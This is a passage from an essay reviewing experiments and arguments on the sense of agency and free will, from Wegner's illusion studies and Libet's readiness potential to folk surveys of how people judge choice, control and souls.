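The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The partner often failed to force the stop cleanly, so each interval has usable ratings from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students, and only eight students have them for all four. The effect of timing was only narrowly significant at the 5% level. The scale's wording is also a problem, because its lower end is "I allowed the stop to happen" rather than "my partner did it". A student who had her fingers on the board and had agreed to stop during the music could reasonably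 think she had some part in every stop. If students gave only 56 out of 100 to stops they had freely made, the joint task may have left them unsure about all the stops.

### Someone else's hands

In the next set of experiments, the participants knew they weren't making the movements. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had each participant stand in front of a mirror in a smock, arms down and out of sight. A hidden helper stood close behind and put gloved hands forward through the sleeves, so that they appeared where the participant's own hands would be. The helper then followed recorded instructions, such as to wave or give the OK sign.

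In the first experiment, 16 participants heard the instructions along with the helper and 17 heard nothing. They then rated how much control they felt over the arms and how much they felt they were consciously willing the arms to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average of the two ratings was 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not. Hearing the instructions didn't significantly change how much the arms looked or felt like the participants' own.

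The second experiment, with 137 Harvard students, tested whether hearing any instructions at all would raise the ratings. It added a third group, who heard instructions that did not match what the hands did. Their average rating was 1.77, about the same as the 1.74 from those who heard nothing, while those who heard matching instructions gave 2.46.

The researchers also wanted a measure that participants couldn't easily adjust to please them. The helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the movements, while the researchers measured the participant's skin conductance, which rises with arousal. All three groups reacted about equally to the first snap. The group that had heard the right instructions reacted just as strongly to the second, while the other two reacted much less. Wegner and his colleagues suggest that this group had come to feel some empathy with the hands.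 But participants who reported more control did not react more strongly (the correlation was 0.05), so the feeling of control may not have contributed to the reaction.

The third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing of the instructions. It also tested whether participants felt control only because they were secretly making small movements of their own.

| What the participant heard and did | Average control rating |
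|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 1.82 |
| Heard each instruction 3 seconds after the helper | 1.71 |
| Heard it at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Heard it 3 seconds before the helper | 2.55 |
| Heard it at the same time and copied the movement slightly | 2.87 |
| Heard it at the same time and tapped their own legs | 2.32 |

The four groups that knew the movements in advance gave an average rating of 2.47, significantly higher than the 1.76 from the other two. This supports the priority principle. But the group in the third row, which did what participants had done in the earlier experiments, gave barely higher ratings than the people who heard nothing. Copying the movements raised ratings further. When participants tapped, which should have suppressed any secret copying, their ratings were somewhat higher than those given without advance knowledge, but the difference just missed significance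 (p = 0.06). So the effect can probably occur without any matching movement.

No group's average in these experiments reached 4, the midpoint of the scale. Wegner and colleagues attribute this to the power of exclusivity, since everybody knew that the arms belonged to someone else. It also means that hardly anyone believed they were controlling the arms. The participants had a faint feeling of control that they knew was wrong, much as one line in a visual illusion still looks longer after you have measured both.

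### A curse, a free throw and the Super Bowl

Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, in *Everyday Magical Powers* (2006), extended the theory beyond bodily movement. In their first study, participants played witch doctor and stuck pins in a voodoo doll that stood for another person. The "victim", who was working for the researchers, then reported a slight headache. He had behaved normally with half the participants, but with the other half he had arrived late, littered, and worn a T-shirt reading "Stupid people shouldn't breed".

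The researchers excluded five people who saw through the story, leaving 31. These participants answered three questions, on a scale from 1 to 9, about whether they had caused the headache, whether the voodoo had affected it, and whether they had tried to do harm. The average was 3.94 for those who had met the rude victim and 2.02 for the others. In a follow-up, the researchers told participants to think either evil or neutral thoughts about a victim who had done nothing to annoy them. The average was 3.94 after evil thoughts and 2.76 after neutral ones. Participants in the follow-up also felt guiltier after evil thoughts, whereas those who had met the rude victim in the first experiment felt no guiltier than the others.

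The question about trying to do harm complicates this, because someone who dislikes the victim may well stick the pins in with more malice and so be right to say that she tried. But participants also tended to give higher ratings on the questions about causing the headache.

The second study used positive thoughts. A blindfolded man, also working for the researchers, threw a small basketball eight times and usually scored, because he could see through the blindfold. Before each throw, a spectator pictured either the ball going in or the man lifting a dumbbell. Another participant, the witness, knew what the spectator was picturing. Both rated the spectator's influence on the successful shots on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.38 when the spectator had pictured the ball going in and 1.63 when she had pictured the dumbbell. Witnesses' ratings did not differ significantly from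 spectators' ratings.

The witnesses were judging what someone else's thoughts had done, so they had no feeling of will to report. If they give the same answer as the spectators, the spectators may also have been judging causes, and the rating need not measure a special inner feeling.

Pronin and colleagues then approached 67 fans at a Princeton basketball game. Fans who had thought beforehand about what each player could contribute felt more responsible for the team's play than fans who had thought about how to pick the players out of a crowd (2.24 against 1.57, where 2 means "very slightly" and 6 is the maximum). More than half an hour passed between the thoughts and the ratings, whereas Wegner and Wheatley had allowed 30 seconds. But the first group may have kept thinking about the players' contributions during the game.

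Among 58 people who had watched the Super Bowl on television, those who had thought more about the game felt more responsible for the result (a correlation of 0.40). This was just as true of fans of the losing team, so people weren't simply taking credit for a win. But the researchers didn't control how much anyone thought about the game, and keen fans may both think more and feel more involved.

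### Later tests

Researchers have repeated the experiment with the hands several times. Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues (2017), in *Ageing and agency*, ran it twice, showing each participant both hands that matched the instructions and hands that didn't. Younger adults' control ratings averaged 3.36 with matching instructions and 1.39 without in the first experiment, and 3.22 and 1.25 in the second. Adults with average ages of 64 and 71 showed an effect about a third as large. In both experiments, matching instructions also made the arm feel more like the participant's own, which Wegner's group had not found.

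Van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt (2022) ran another version, reported in *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*. Their 48 participants gave an average agency rating of 3.71 after matching instructions and 2.35 after mismatched ones. But one of the four questions behind these averages was how well participants could predict the partner's movements, which is easy after hearing a matching instruction.

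Participants then did a task in which two people sit side by side and each responds to one shape. People usually respond faster when their shape appears on their own side of the screen, but this advantage largely disappears if the other person isn't doing the other half of the task. Psychologists therefore use the advantage to measure how far people represent a partner's actions along with their own. Feeling more control over the partner's hand didn't change the advantage. So the instructions changed what people reported without changing how they acted with the partner, at least in this task.

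Van der Weiden and colleagues also list many studies that found the effect with other actions and outcomes. The one most like I Spy is by Aarts, Custers and Wegner. Participants tried to stop a square moving on a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. They took more credit for the stop if they had just seen the position where the square would stop. Studies like this support the general idea better than they support the particular numbers from I Spy.

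A more serious worry is that participants may feel what the experiment seems to call for. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020) reports that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also report stronger effects in the rubber hand illusion, in which a fake hand feels like one's own. The paper predicts the same for reported changes in the sense of agency. In the first experiment with the mirror, no participant could state the hypothesis when asked, but people can respond to a suggestion without being able to state it.

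There is also evidence for the opposite error. *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own* (2019) reports that some participants felt a cursor was moving automatically even though they knew they were controlling it, a small automatism produced in a laboratory.

Illusions of control may be more reasonable than the name suggests. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020), people often claimed control over events they had not influenced, but tended to do so when their actions happened to correlate with the events. Simulations showed that sensitivity to these chance correlations was enough to produce the illusion. This fits Wegner's idea that people infer their own influence from evidence, though here the evidence concerned their actions rather than their thoughts.

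### Comparing predicted with actual movement

The main rival to Wegner's theory is the comparator model, which explains the sense of agency through the system that controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes how that system works. A person's goal sets a desired state of the body, such as a hand on a cup, and the motor system issues a command to reach it. The system then uses feedback from the senses to compare the hand's actual position with the desired one, and sends a corrected command if they differ.

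Waiting for the senses makes corrections slow, so the system also predicts the result of each command and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the movement feels like one's own. If someone else pushes the hand, no prediction matches the movement, so it doesn't feel like one's own.

Unlike an inference from thoughts, the comparator model explains why people feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, and so why it is so hard to tickle oneself. A prediction can weaken the sensation as it arrives, whereas an inference made afterwards comes too late. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) gives this weakening as an example of what Wegner's theory has trouble explaining. The comparator model, in turn, has trouble explaining the mirror experiments, because a participant who keeps still issues no command and so has no prediction to compare with the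 movement of the hands.

Some evidence fits both theories. Frith and Done found in 1989 that people with schizophrenia who felt that something alien controlled their actions were worse than other patients at correcting errors in a video game when they couldn't see the results of their movements. A defender of the comparator model can say that these patients' predictions are faulty. Wegner and Wheatley say that these patients lack a clear thought of what they are doing, so nothing in their minds is consistent with the movement they then see.

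The theories may also be about slightly different things. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* (2024) distinguishes the judgement of agency, a conscious assessment of whether one did something, from the feeling of agency, a more basic sensation that depends on comparing predicted and actual outcomes. Researchers usually study the judgement with questionnaires and the feeling indirectly. One indirect method uses the fact that when people cause a sound by moving voluntarily, the gap between the movement and the sound seems shorter to them than it is. Wegner's ratings are closer to judgements. Antusch and colleagues, whose work van der Weiden and colleagues discuss, found no sign of the feeling of agency when participants didn't move, even if they could predict exactly what would happen.

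Cioffi and colleagues call the choice between internal signals and external cues a false dichotomy, and many researchers now think that people combine the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. A simple version of this can be written as

agency = (R₁ × body + R₂ × situation) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two kinds of cue. Take a participant in front of the mirror. Her body tells her that she isn't moving, which counts as 0, and the hands do exactly what she has just heard, which counts as 1. If the cues are equally reliable, the result is 0.5. If the signals from her body are three times as reliable, it is 0.25, and the illusion is half as strong.

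This could explain why the illusion is weaker in older adults, if they rely more on signals from the body. In Cioffi and colleagues' second experiment, the older group was better at counting heartbeats without touching the pulse and, with eyes closed, at placing one finger to mirror the position of the other. But they tested only 17 older and 18 younger people, and did not directly measure how much weight anyone gave to each cue.

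In everyday action, the two kinds of cue nearly always agree. A woman who reaches for a cup has just thought of reaching for it, nobody else is moving her arm, and the arm goes where her motor system predicted. To make people misjudge their control over a movement, Wegner had to hide a partner's contribution to it or put someone else's hands where the participant's own would normally be.

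## Whether Wegner's findings show that conscious will causes nothing

Wegner called his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, and some readers concluded that psychology had disproved free will. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can feel that they willed something they did not cause, and can cause something without feeling that they willed it.
2. So the feeling of conscious will is an inference, not a direct perception of thoughts causing actions.
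3. So conscious thoughts do not cause actions.
4. People have free will only if their conscious thoughts cause some of their actions.
5. So nobody has free will.

Wegner clearly asserts the first two steps but is less consistent about the third. In the book he wrote that "the real causal mechanisms underlying behavior are never present in consciousness", and he compared intentions to a car's turn signals, which show where the car is about to go but do not steer it. But in 2004, replying to 23 commentaries on the book, he considered whether thought can still cause action and answered "Of course it can". He said his theory was about the feeling of will, and that only experiments could settle what conscious thoughts cause. He doesn't defend the fourth step at all. He regards free will as a feeling and determinism as a process, and thinks it a mistake to treat them as rivals.

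The philosopher Stephen Morris sums up the implication of Wegner's view as "no conscious will equals no free will", although he grants that Wegner has not ruled out some causal role for consciousness. Robert Kane, a leading libertarian whom Nahmias quotes, thinks that if conscious willing turned out to be illusory, every account of free will, compatibilist or not, would fail.

### A feeling that is sometimes wrong

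Wegner argued that if the feeling of will came directly from the cause of the action, it could never be mistaken. A few false feelings of will are therefore enough to refute the idea that the feeling is always correct.

Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins, two of the 2004 commentators, accepted this much and objected only to calling it an illusion. A real illusion persists after we have found it out, they argued, but we can stop believing that we directly perceive how our thoughts cause our actions, because that belief is a mistaken theory.

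But Wegner went further and said that because the feeling can be mistaken, it is never correct. He thought the mind would otherwise need one system to produce genuine feelings of will, another to produce false ones, and a third to switch between them. Yet his own model has only one system, which infers from signs whether we caused something, and he says it is right much of the time. So by "never correct" he can only mean that the feeling never comes directly from the cause.

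Vision works in much the same way. The brain infers the size and distance of a boat from a small image on the retina, and sometimes gets them wrong. Nahmias (2008), in *The Psychology of Free Will*, compares illusions of will to visual illusions, in which a generally reliable system goes wrong because the situation is unusual. The philosopher Tim Bayne has also argued that an experience of agency can usually be accurate even though it is open to error. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, adds that the feeling is probably accurate only at a coarse level. A woman can tell that she is reaching for a cup without noticing the small corrections her fingers make.

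Wegner may also have misdescribed the inference that produces the feeling of will. Johannes Schultz, Natalie Sebanz and Chris Frith pointed to patients with schizophrenia who intend a movement and make it with nobody else involved, yet still feel that an alien force is controlling them. Priority, consistency and exclusivity all seem to hold, but the feeling of will is missing, so the three principles may not be enough to produce it.

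### The feeling of willing and the intention

The philosophers Alfred Mele and Richard Holton both object that Wegner's argument fails to distinguish the intention to do something from the feeling of doing it. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to post a letter, and posts it at noon. She has the intention from breakfast onwards, and as she drops the letter into the box, she also feels that she is doing it. Even if that feeling causes nothing, the intention may be why she posted the letter.

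Valerie Hardcastle made a similar point about hunger. Hunger pangs signal that the body needs food, and they are often wrong, but nobody infers from this that bodies never need food or that the need has no effects.

The third step therefore requires evidence about intentions, and most of Wegner's evidence is about the feeling. The I Spy ratings, for instance, concern stops that the students had not made, so they can't show what produces a stop when a student does choose it. The psychologist John Kihlstrom pointed out a different problem with the cases of hypnosis and Ouija boards. In these cases people do something voluntarily but believe that it is happening by itself. It would be odd to infer from this that people are also wrong when they believe they are acting voluntarily.

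Morris replies that Nahmias has no hard evidence that ordinary actions differ from the unusual ones. Morris is right that this is a factual question and that calling hypnosis unusual can't settle it. But the third step is also a factual claim, and the unusual cases don't establish it. We need to know whether people behave differently when their conscious thoughts are different.

Joachim Krueger, another commentator, doubted that an experiment could find out whether conscious will causes anything. A researcher can play a word through headphones, but can't make a person will something without taking the choice away from her. Researchers can, however, ask some people and not others to make a plan.

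### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", which he calls implementation intentions. Mele cites this research as evidence that conscious intentions change behaviour.

In a 1997 study, Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women to write down where and when they would examine their breasts for lumps in the coming month. Among the women who strongly intended to do it, all who had written a plan did so, compared with 53% of those who had not. In another, very small study, patients in opiate withdrawal had to write a short CV by five in the afternoon. In the morning, some of them planned when and where they would write it, while the others planned when and where they would have lunch. Of those who had planned the writing, 80% finished on time, compared with none of the others.

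Results as dramatic as these are not typical. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where

d = (average with a plan − average without) / standard deviation.

If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer later analyzed 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on what each test measured. Even the smallest of these effects is a real difference produced by a few moments of thought.

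These studies cannot rule out that the brain activity involved in planning causes the action while the conscious experience of planning contributes nothing, since nobody has compared a conscious plan with the same brain activity without the experience. But this doubt applies to other conscious experiences too, such as pain, and does not depend on Wegner's experiments. If a conscious intention is a state of the brain, as most scientists assume, then the intention and the brain activity are not competing explanations of the action.

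Gollwitzer thinks an if-then plan works by handing control over to the situation, so that once the situation arises, the person starts to act almost automatically. A woman who made such a plan last week may therefore carry it out with hardly any feeling of deciding to, although she acts partly because of her earlier conscious decision. Nahmias thinks this is the kind of influence free will requires. For example, before he gives a lecture, he considers what he wants to say, and he then speaks without first forming an intention to say each sentence.

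Morris doesn't think such plans give people enough control. He imagines two men with the same conscious plan to rob a bank. As they stand outside, unconscious brain processes make one go in and the other go home. Morris concludes that neither acts freely, because the plan was the same and did not settle what either did. His conclusion is plausible if the plan was only a vague inclination, but less so if the robber had resolved to go in when the guard left for lunch, saw the guard leave, and went in.

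### Libet's clock

The argument's third step also draws support from an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a dot move round a clock face and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in the brain's electrical activity that usually comes before a voluntary movement. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move.

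| Time before the movement | Event |
|---|---|
| About 550 milliseconds | The readiness potential begins |
| About 200 milliseconds | The participant becomes aware of an urge to move, by her own report |
| 0 | The wrist flexes |

The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. (Some accounts put the urge at 150 milliseconds before the movement, because Libet corrected for a small error in how people read the clock.) Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it. Wegner suggested that the conscious intention "might just be a loose end" and that, like the movement, it is an effect of earlier brain activity.

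Later studies used brain scans to look for activity that came even earlier before a decision. In 2013 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked participants to decide spontaneously whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen. Up to four seconds before the reported decision, activity in one region of the brain predicted the choice with 59.5% accuracy. Over 200 decisions, that is 119 correct predictions, compared with about 100 from tossing a coin. As Shepherd reports, Mele thinks the scans may have picked up an early leaning. Someone who has just added twice may be inclined to subtract next without having decided to.

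The readiness potential may not be a decision either. Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an experienced meditator to notice the urge to move and then hold off for as long as possible. The readiness potential began before the urge, as usual, but the meditator waited up to three seconds before moving. Perhaps the brain was preparing an urge, which a person can act on or resist.

Libet thought people could consciously veto a movement in the last fraction of a second. Morris objects that a conscious veto would presumably have unconscious causes as well. It probably would, but this is a problem only for someone who thinks a conscious decision with earlier causes does nothing. Nahmias traces that thought to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain. On that view, if the brain starts first, the mind comes too late to make a difference. If conscious thoughts are brain processes, we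 should expect other brain processes to lead up to them.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg gave the example of Lee Boyd Malvo, one of the two snipers who killed people around Washington in 2002. Malvo's will to shoot could still have played a part in the shootings even though it had earlier causes, perhaps including the influence of the older man he was with.

*The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to flex the wrist before the readiness potential began. They only had to pick a moment, and they had no reason to prefer one to another. But a man wondering whether to take a wallet has reasons on both sides. Even if an unconscious process picks arbitrary moments for us, we would need separate evidence that it also makes decisions like his.

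### A threshold and some noise

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is not preparation for anything. Brain activity drifts up and down all the time. If a person has no particular reason to move now, she may simply move when the drift happens to reach a threshold. Their model is roughly

change in x = (I − kx) × Δt + noise,

where x is the level of activity, I is a weak constant push towards moving that comes from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and Δt is a short step of time. Suppose that I = 0.1 and k = 0.5. The push and the leak balance when x = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so x hovers around 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, she won't move until a run of upward noise carries x over it.

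To see the readiness potential, researchers usually align many brain recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. If we averaged a river's water level in the same way over the weeks before every flood in a century, the curve would climb towards the flood, because a river has to be high before it can overflow. No particular event need have happened on the day the curve began to rise. The readiness potential could likewise rise before each movement without any event in the brain marking its start.

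On this model, people decide to move when activity crosses the threshold, at about the time they say they felt the urge. Libet's 350-millisecond gap would then be a product of the averaging, and people's reports would be roughly correct. Single recordings also don't all match the average. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the shift before a button press is negative in only about two thirds of trials and positive in the rest.

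The debate was still open in 2025. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, did not use the clock, which many researchers distrust. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to stop themselves from pressing and say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier similar studies had found a readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes, which suggested that the potential did reflect a conscious intention.

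Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some of those people had been too close to moving to stop, so they set aside the trials on which someone pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. In the 20 participants whose recordings they analysed, the build-up appeared only on those trials. When people managed to stop, the size of the readiness potential before the tone was unrelated to whether they said they had been preparing. When the researchers recombined the two kinds of trial, the earlier result reappeared. They conclude that the readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention, and that people can sometimes consult the drifting activity when asked about it.

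In a rival to Schurger's model, activity climbs steadily at a speed that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The rival model explains the shape of the readiness potential and the waiting times about as well, and some researchers think that nothing yet favours noise as the explanation. In both models, however, the start of the rise is not the moment of an unconscious decision. Supporters of the third step can therefore no longer assume that Libet measured an unconscious decision, although neither model proves that conscious intentions cause movements.

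### Denying the fourth premise

If free will is flexible control, as some compatibilists think, people can have it whether or not their conscious thoughts cause anything, so the fourth premise is false. A participant in Libet's experiment would have kept her wrist still if someone had offered her $100 not to move for a minute. That is enough for incentive-responsiveness, and the readiness potential is no evidence against it. List's theory is more vulnerable to findings from neuroscience, because it requires a person's intentions to make the difference to what she does. But he doesn't require anyone to feel those intentions, so the feeling of will could be a complete illusion without violating his conditions.

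Gene Heyman, a psychologist who commented on Wegner's book, thought that the feeling of will detects this kind of control. Offering a reward can change a wink but not a reflex blink, and normally only the wink feels willed. On his view the feeling is like a sense, which detects something real but is sometimes wrong about it. Wegner answered that his book "simply assumes intelligent goal-seeking behavior", and that he had never meant to question it. So he and the control theorists hardly disagree about what people can do.

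Many compatibilists can't reply in this way because, as Nahmias notes, they require conscious reflection to be able to guide behaviour, which is a version of the fourth premise. They have to reject the third step instead. They can accept that the conscious intention in the last half second before an act doesn't cause it, as can Neil Levy, who ties responsibility to awareness of what makes an act right or wrong. Because they still need conscious deliberation to affect behaviour at least sometimes, the evidence on if-then plans matters more to them than Libet's timing experiments.

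Denying the fourth premise doesn't protect free will from every finding in psychology. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané played students a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought several others were listening. Nahmias thinks results like this threaten free will more than Wegner's do, because most people don't notice that a group influences them and don't think it should. If people often respond to things that are not reasons, they have less control than they suppose, whether or not conscious will causes their actions.

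### What the feeling is for

Wegner thought that the feeling of will does not cause the action it accompanies, but that it does influence later ones. He called it an authorship emotion, which marks certain events as our own doing and helps us remember them. It helps a woman distinguish a light she has switched on from one that has flickered on by itself. If she feels that she hurt a friend on purpose, she may feel guilty, apologise, and behave differently next time. Michael Young pointed out that the diagram in the book had no arrow for these later effects, and Wegner agreed that they exist.

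Wegner also thought that the feeling of conscious will sustains people's sense of responsibility, and that it may affect their moral lives more than the truth about what caused their actions. The feeling can mislead them. A child who steps on a crack in the pavement may feel guilty if her mother then hurts her back. Some helpers in facilitated communication made the opposite error, typing false accusations of abuse without feeling that they were writing them. We might excuse these helpers because they did not know what they were doing, but then their ignorance is the excuse, and the missing feeling matters mainly because it left them ignorant.

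This makes it hard to see why the mark of authorship has to be a feeling. Wegner's answer was that an emotion ties an act to the self more firmly than the thought "this act is mine". That may well be true of human beings, who forget a great deal and care about what they feel. But the machine in the café could keep an accurate record of everything it had done, including the theft, and use the record to change its behaviour. It would know that the theft was its own act, though it could not feel guilty about it.

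## Evidence that people judge free will by choice and control

Philosophers who disagree about the machine in the café disagree partly about what "free will" means. Other people use the phrase too, and one way to find out what they mean by it is to ask them. Monroe and Malle, in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice* (2010), had students at the University of Oregon explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. They sorted the 180 usable answers by what each one mentioned. (Some mentioned more than one thing.)

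| Mentioned in the answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Making a decision or choice | 65% |
| Doing what one wants | 33% |
| Being free of internal or external constraints | 29% |
| Being in control of one's actions | 6% |
| Thinking rationally | 4% |
| A soul | None |

This is close to Hume's idea of liberty. One student wrote of a decision "completely untouched by outside factors", but Monroe and Malle think even this student meant freedom from pressure, not from causes.

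They then told the same students that, according to neuroscientists, neural impulses cause all our behaviour and free will is a false impression. Of the 175 who responded, 26% found this believable, 49% did not, and the rest wavered. Ninety-four students offered a counterargument, and 52 of them appealed to people's ability to choose. Most of the 52 asserted that people can choose, but did not say how.

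Monroe and Malle needed no category for consciousness when they sorted the definitions. This is only weak evidence that the students thought consciousness unnecessary for free will, because they may have taken it for granted and left it out.

People can less easily take consciousness for granted when the agent isn't human. In interviews published in 2014, Monroe and Malle asked 39 members of the public what abilities an organism or a robot would need to have free will. Lam and Yeung (2025) report in their systematic review, *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, that 81% named choice, 35% the ability to resist constraints, 28% a soul and 22% consciousness. Only eight or nine people therefore mentioned consciousness, about as many as said the agent would have to be able to move around.

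Monroe and Malle also timed people's judgements about described actions, in two studies with 53 and 46 participants. People inferred free will about as fast as they inferred intention, choice and options, but took significantly longer to judge whether an act was uncaused. It therefore seems unlikely that they judge whether an act was free by first deciding whether it had causes.

Stillman, Baumeister and Mele (2011) asked some of their 99 students to recall something they had done of their own free will, and others to recall something they had done that was not of their own free will. According to Lam and Yeung, the free acts involved more conscious deliberation. They also tended to go against outside influence, fit the person's moral beliefs, achieve a goal and turn out well. Powerful people appeared more often in the stories of unfree acts.

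This somewhat supports the idea that free will involves reflective consciousness. But a student who spends a month wondering whether to change course is also comparing options and adjusting her plans, so she exercises more control as well as more reflection. And someone trying to remember a free act is more likely to recall that decision than the last time she said "thank you" out of habit, even if she would call both free.

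### A soul or a choice

When asked directly, many people do say that free will requires a soul. David Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore, and 77% of the US group and 83% of the Singapore group thought an immaterial soul necessary. However, 86% and 92% agreed with both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will, which contradict each other. People may agree with a general statement about free will without using it when they judge somebody.

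Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Malle tested this in two experiments, which Brown University (2014) describes. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters:

- an ordinary human
- an "akratic" human, who cannot use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

The volunteers read about seven things the character did wrong, some more serious than others, and rated how much blame the character deserved for each. They then answered questions about the character's capacities, including the ability to choose and form intentions, and about whether the character had a soul.

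Most volunteers thought that the ordinary human and the akratic human both had souls, but that of these two only the ordinary human had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will but generally thought it had no soul. They blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the akratic human and the robot least. The best predictors of judgments of both free will and blame were whether the character could choose, could act intentionally, and was free from other people's control, while having a soul predicted little.

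The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four of the characters to vary soul and choice separately.

| | Soul | No soul |
|---|---|---|
| Can choose | Ordinary human | Cyborg |
| Cannot choose | Akratic human | Robot |

As with the four thieves, only the two mixed cases, here the cyborg and the akratic human, can show which feature makes the difference. In the Brown University analysis, the part played by having a soul alone was 7% for free will and zero for blame. Soul and choice also shared some predictive value that could not be assigned to either, but nearly all of it came from the robot. The volunteers weren't unusually sceptical about souls, since 68% said they believed in them.

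A soul is not the same thing as consciousness, though. Readers presumably took the akratic human, who resembles the compulsive thief, to be conscious and still denied him free will, so they did not treat consciousness as sufficient. The second experiment is much weaker evidence about whether they thought it necessary, because no character clearly had choice without experience. The cyborg has a human brain, so readers probably assumed that it had experiences, and the robot lacked choice as well as a soul.

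Shepherd argues that people care whether conscious states produce an action. The akratic human fails that test too, because his thoughts cannot control his actions. His case therefore counts against the claim that being conscious is enough for free will, but not against the claim that a free act needs a conscious cause.

Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, ran five experiments with a total of 1,596 people. Describing someone as lacking a soul lowered readers' ratings of his free will. But Lam and Yeung report that 83% of this effect was explained by how far readers thought he could make conscious decisions, and the remainder was not statistically significant. So readers may care about a soul mainly because they think people need one to make conscious decisions.

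"The ability to make conscious decisions" combines consciousness and decision-making, which we want to separate. A reader who says that a man without a soul can't make conscious decisions may think that he has no experiences, that he doesn't really decide, or both. The experiments show that this ability matters more to people than the soul does, but they can't show whether it matters because of the consciousness or the decision-making.

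### Conscious people under constraint

Vonasch and colleagues also found lower free will ratings for characters who acted at gunpoint, followed a superior's orders, had been drugged, had received a subliminal message, or had an addiction and no wish to quit. The drug and the subliminal message might change a character's awareness as well as his control. The gun and the orders are better tests of whether control matters, because they leave him fully conscious.

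People rate those who act at gunpoint as less free, even though someone in that position, like the bank cashier, is both conscious and responsive to incentives. This is evidence against both simple hypotheses, because it suggests that most people consider neither feature enough for free will. The lower ratings make more sense if people think free will requires a choice that follows the agent's own desires and is reasonably free of pressure, as Monroe and Malle's students said.

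Lam and Yeung point out that such results are ambiguous, because readers may think either that the cashier has less free will or that she has as much as ever but can't exercise it just now. In Monroe and Malle's interviews, 94% of people said that free will can be lost, and they gave coercion (63%), brain damage (40%) and physical limitations such as paralysis (37%) as ways to lose it. But being locked up doesn't seem to make people stop believing that they have free will. Laurene and colleagues found that adolescents in detention centres and adults in jail scored 76% and 79% of the maximum for belief in free will, about the same as the 79% that Rakos and colleagues had found among school and university students.

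Addiction resembles the case of the compulsive thief. In 2017 studies by Vonasch and others, 201 people in the United States and 121 in Germany rated the free will of characters who became addicted, quit and relapsed. Ratings fell when the addiction began and did not return to their original level when the character quit. This happened even with things that are only loosely called addictive.

The lasting drop is hard to explain with a control theory, because someone who has just given up a drug has shown considerable control. Perhaps readers thought he would have to struggle for the rest of his life to do what other people do easily. Or they may have thought less of him once they heard he was an addict.

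In an experiment with 44 students, Jason Shepard (not the Shepherd of the other experiments) and Reuter compared neuroscientists who use a device to predict a person's choice with those who use it to manipulate the choice. The figures for free will were 86% with prediction and 23% with manipulation. As in Murray and Lombrozo's stories, people seem to object to interference with how someone normally decides, not to another person knowing what he will do.

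In two studies with a total of 812 people, Taylor and colleagues found that participants attributed more free will to someone who had had a choice in the past. The researchers distinguish direct free will, over what someone does now, from indirect free will, over something that follows from an earlier free choice. A man who breaks a vase during a seizure after deciding not to take his medicine has at most indirect free will.

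None of these experiments tests incentive-responsiveness by itself. Coercion changes the incentives without changing whether the person responds to them. Addiction may make someone less responsive, but it doesn't have to, as the patients who gave up cocaine for vouchers show. Readers told that a character is addicted therefore have to guess what he would do for money or under threat. Going by Lam and Yeung's descriptions, none of the 36 studies in their review varied only whether the agent would have acted differently for a different reward or penalty.

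Such a study would not be hard to design. All participants could read about a conscious man who takes a wallet from an empty café. One group would learn that he would have left it if a guard had been at the door, a second that only a gun would have stopped him, and a third that nothing would have. The researchers would have to tell the last two groups why a guard would not have stopped him. Otherwise, some participants would assume he had a compulsion and others that he didn't mind prison. The answers would also show how strong an incentive people would count, which the incentive theory does not specify.

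### Why the review is inconclusive about consciousness

Lam and Yeung's review covers 18 articles, with 36 studies and 10,176 participants. They conclude that most people understand free will mainly as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of constraint. This conclusion is fairly secure because researchers reached it by different methods, including definitions, interviews, reaction times and vignettes. Feldman and colleagues found that people reported a stronger belief in free will when they recalled past choices than when they recalled past actions.

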